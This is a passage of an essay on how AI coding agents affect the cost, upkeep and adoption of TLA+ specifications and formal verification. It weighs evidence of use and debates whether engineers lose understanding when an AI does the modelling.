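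Keles and colleagues claim that AI agents invert the economics of code review and formal verification. Previously, any team could review all its code, while formal verification took months of specialist work. Now agents can write TLA+ specifications, simulations and bounded proofs while they program, but people can't read code as fast as agents produce it. At Datadog, reviewers increasingly check which invariants passed and which simulated runs the agents tried, instead of reading every change.

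Datadog hasn't published a cost comparison between the two methods. Keles and colleagues also advise teams to invest in checks in proportion to the cost of failure, which is the same calculation as before except that the checks now cost less.

If AI makes proofs cheap enough, engineers might use TLA+ less. Helwer says engineers used to choose between a full proof and a model check that gave perhaps 80% of the confidence for 20% of the effort. Now they can pay an AI company for a decent chance of a proof that nobody can understand. Helwer predicts that being easy to understand won't be enough to keep model checkers like TLC relevant, so formal methods could spread while engineers use TLC less.

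### Notation and labour

AI has largely removed the notation barrier, at least for people who use the best models, as A. Jesse Jiryu Davis of MongoDB says in *intro to tla plus for the llm era*. *AI-Assisted Formal Methods* shows how high the barrier was, since even its experienced author needed a cheat sheet for every specification. A year before the successful trial with Opus 4.5, the same engineer tried DeepSeek R1 on Raft and spent more time correcting its syntax than writing the specification by hand would have taken. Weaker models still often get the syntax wrong. In the test by Bisharat and colleagues, at most 26.6% of attempts got past the parser.

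Training may become shorter too. MongoDB once ran a two-day TLA+ workshop, and only one or two participants went on to write models. *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* (2026) describes a second workshop, in May 2026, which the organisers kept "aggressively short" because AI could now help. The shorter format reflects how much they expect AI to help, but the best measure of its success is how many participants still write specifications months later.

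AI also greatly reduces the labour. In the two-phase commit trial, the engineer often corrected the English description and had the AI rewrite the whole specification, which took seconds, instead of repairing a faulty specification by hand. But anyone who wants to understand the new version has to read all of it, because the AI may have changed parts that were already right.

### Upkeep and the link to the code

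AI makes proofs easier to maintain but can make specifications harder to maintain. When a code change breaks a proof, the failure is visible and an agent can repair it. Lean (2026) reports that Claude handled proof repair and other routine work in a 39,000-line project about the smart-contract language Move, although people still had to supply new proof strategies.

Agents change code more often than people do, and an outdated specification may not cause any visible failure. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes changing a rule for shopping carts from 30 days to 90. All the tests still passed, and every requirement was still linked to its test, but nobody had updated the tests to check for 90 days. Each additional document about the same rule is another place where this can happen.

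AI has made its most surprising progress on the barrier between specification and code, which it has lowered but not removed. Helwer calls conformance testing a huge pain and says essentially no systems except FoundationDB and TigerBeetle were designed for it. Yet Antithesis, with Claude's help, matched specifications to recorded runs of two existing Raft libraries.

### Choosing properties and justifying the cost

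Someone still has to decide what must be true of the system, and AI has changed this part of the work least. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Hillel Wayne asks how much expertise a person needs before an AI becomes useful for formal methods. If AI cuts the practice needed from 80 hours to 20, many more engineers could use formal methods, but a cut to 75 would change little. Wayne didn't know in March 2026 which was closer, and nobody seems to have measured it since.

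AI has a mixed effect on the business case for writing a specification. In the earlier formula, it strengthens the case by lowering C, the cost of the specification. It may also raise q, the chance that an error does harm, because attackers can use AI too. But AI also makes reviews and tests cheaper, which weakens the case by lowering p, the chance of an error that only the specification would expose.

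The invented job queue example shows how these effects can offset each other. The specification cost $10,000, or two weeks of work, and avoided an expected loss of $2,500. If AI cuts the work to two days, or $2,000, the specification is worth writing. But if an AI reviewer also catches half of the errors that only the specification used to find, the expected benefit falls to $1,250 and the specification loses money again.

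There is some evidence that p doesn't fall to zero. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed, though this is the company's account of its own product. The benefit also remains hard to see, because nobody observes a prevented failure, even when an AI prevents it.

### Signs of curiosity and signs of use

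Interest in TLA+ clearly rose in 2026. Mészáros and colleagues report that Boris Cherny's September post drew about a million views and thousands of bookmarks. Tolmach and Klaus report that the replies split between people who thought verification now took only one prompt and people who thought nobody knew what such proofs verify. Computer Things warned against the "euphoria". Viewing or replying to a post takes seconds, so these reactions can't show that anyone adopted a tool.

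Wayne's count is closer to a measure of use. In March 2026, 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude". If the total was still about 5,000, as he estimated in 2024, that is around 200. The count excludes specifications written with other AI models, or with Claude but without a mention. It includes abandoned experiments, and Wayne regularly sees AI-written specifications that he is fairly sure nobody has run.

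Add-ons now package Cherny's approach for other developers. Pi's *agent-formal-verify* gives five coding agents instructions for using TLA+, Lean and the Rust verifier Kani. The instructions include testing each property against deliberate mistakes, which addresses the problem of empty properties. In late November 2026, its page showed 2,500 downloads in a month and 329 in the latest week, below the monthly average of about 580 a week. One slow week doesn't establish a decline, and downloads may include updates and automated installations.

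Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* names Harmonic, Theorem, Axiom Math and &Truth as AI companies that offer formal verification. Konnov says that many new alternatives to TLC are appearing quickly. Both are evidence that people expect demand for formal verification, but not that these companies and tools already have customers.

The best evidence of sustained use comes from outside distributed protocols. AWS verified its access-policy engine, Cedar, with Lean, and Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library, SymCrypt. Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, says in a quotation published by Lean that "we are verifying code faster than we can write it". Clark Barrett, co-creator of the solver cvc5, told Latent Space that Amazon's production pipelines call cvc5 billions of times a day. Software can call a solver automatically, so that figure doesn't show how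 many engineers write specifications. Barrett runs &Truth and has a commercial interest in the field.

More useful figures for TLA+ would be how many specifications run in a project's automatic checks and what share of them engineers or agents still update a year later. No company seems to have published either figure for AI-written specifications.

### Does the value lie in the modelling?

Some sceptics accept that AI can write good specifications but think engineers lose much of the benefit when an AI does the modelling, because that benefit came from having to think through the design themselves.

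A puzzle from *intro to tla plus for the llm era* illustrates the argument. A can contains white and black beans. At each step, someone removes two beans. If they have the same colour, one white bean goes back in, and otherwise one black bean does. If the last bean is black, what must have been true at the start? Writing the three possible steps in TLA+ means working out how each one changes the two counts:

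| Beans removed | Change in white | Change in black |
|---|---|---|
| Two white | −1 | 0 |
| Two black | +1 | −2 |
| One of each | −1 | 0 |

Black beans disappear only in pairs, so the can must have started with an odd number of them. Anyone who fills in the table is likely to notice this. Davis gave the puzzle to Claude, which wrote a correct specification on the first attempt and answered the question. An engineer who reads only the answer could miss the reason, which would make it harder to predict what happens if the rules change.

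Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that code is a by-product of reaching clarity, and that people can't take responsibility for a program they don't understand. The argument applies even more to specifications, since many engineers write them mainly to reach clarity.

Engineers may need to write models themselves to understand and improve a design, but not to find bugs. Aurora's engineers found a way to speed up its commit protocol while writing models of it. Careful thought alone didn't expose DynamoDB's 35-step bug, and Specula finds bugs without an engineer writing the specifications.

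People who favour AI reply that it takes over the less useful work. The engineer in *AI-Assisted Formal Methods* says that spending less time on syntax and debugging leaves more time to think about invariants and failures. De Moura concedes that writing code by hand used to force people to design carefully. He wants to replace it with "mathematical friction", which would require people to define exactly what "correct" means before the AI writes anything. This works only if people write the properties themselves, or at least question the ones the AI chooses.

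An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give engineers the same protocol design with several planted errors and assign them at random to three groups. The first would write the specification by hand, the second would write the properties and let an AI model the system, and the third would only review an AI's complete specification. Researchers would count the errors each group found, then change a requirement and ask the engineers to predict, without tools, what would break. A second test three months later would show how much they still understood. If the second group did as well as the first, AI could take over the modelling with little loss. If only the first group could predict the effects of the change, the sceptics would be right about understanding, even if all three groups found the same errors.

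For *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had agents write a program for the compression format Zstd under 26 different instructions, including ones to use Lean 4, TLA+, Verus and several kinds of ordinary testing. Luu predicted beforehand, with 52% confidence, that formal methods would not do better than the rest. The experiment measures the agents' code rather than what an engineer learns, and a compression program doesn't involve multiple machines that must agree. Repeating it with a replicated database would show whether telling an agent to use TLA+ improves the kind of system TLA+ was designed for.
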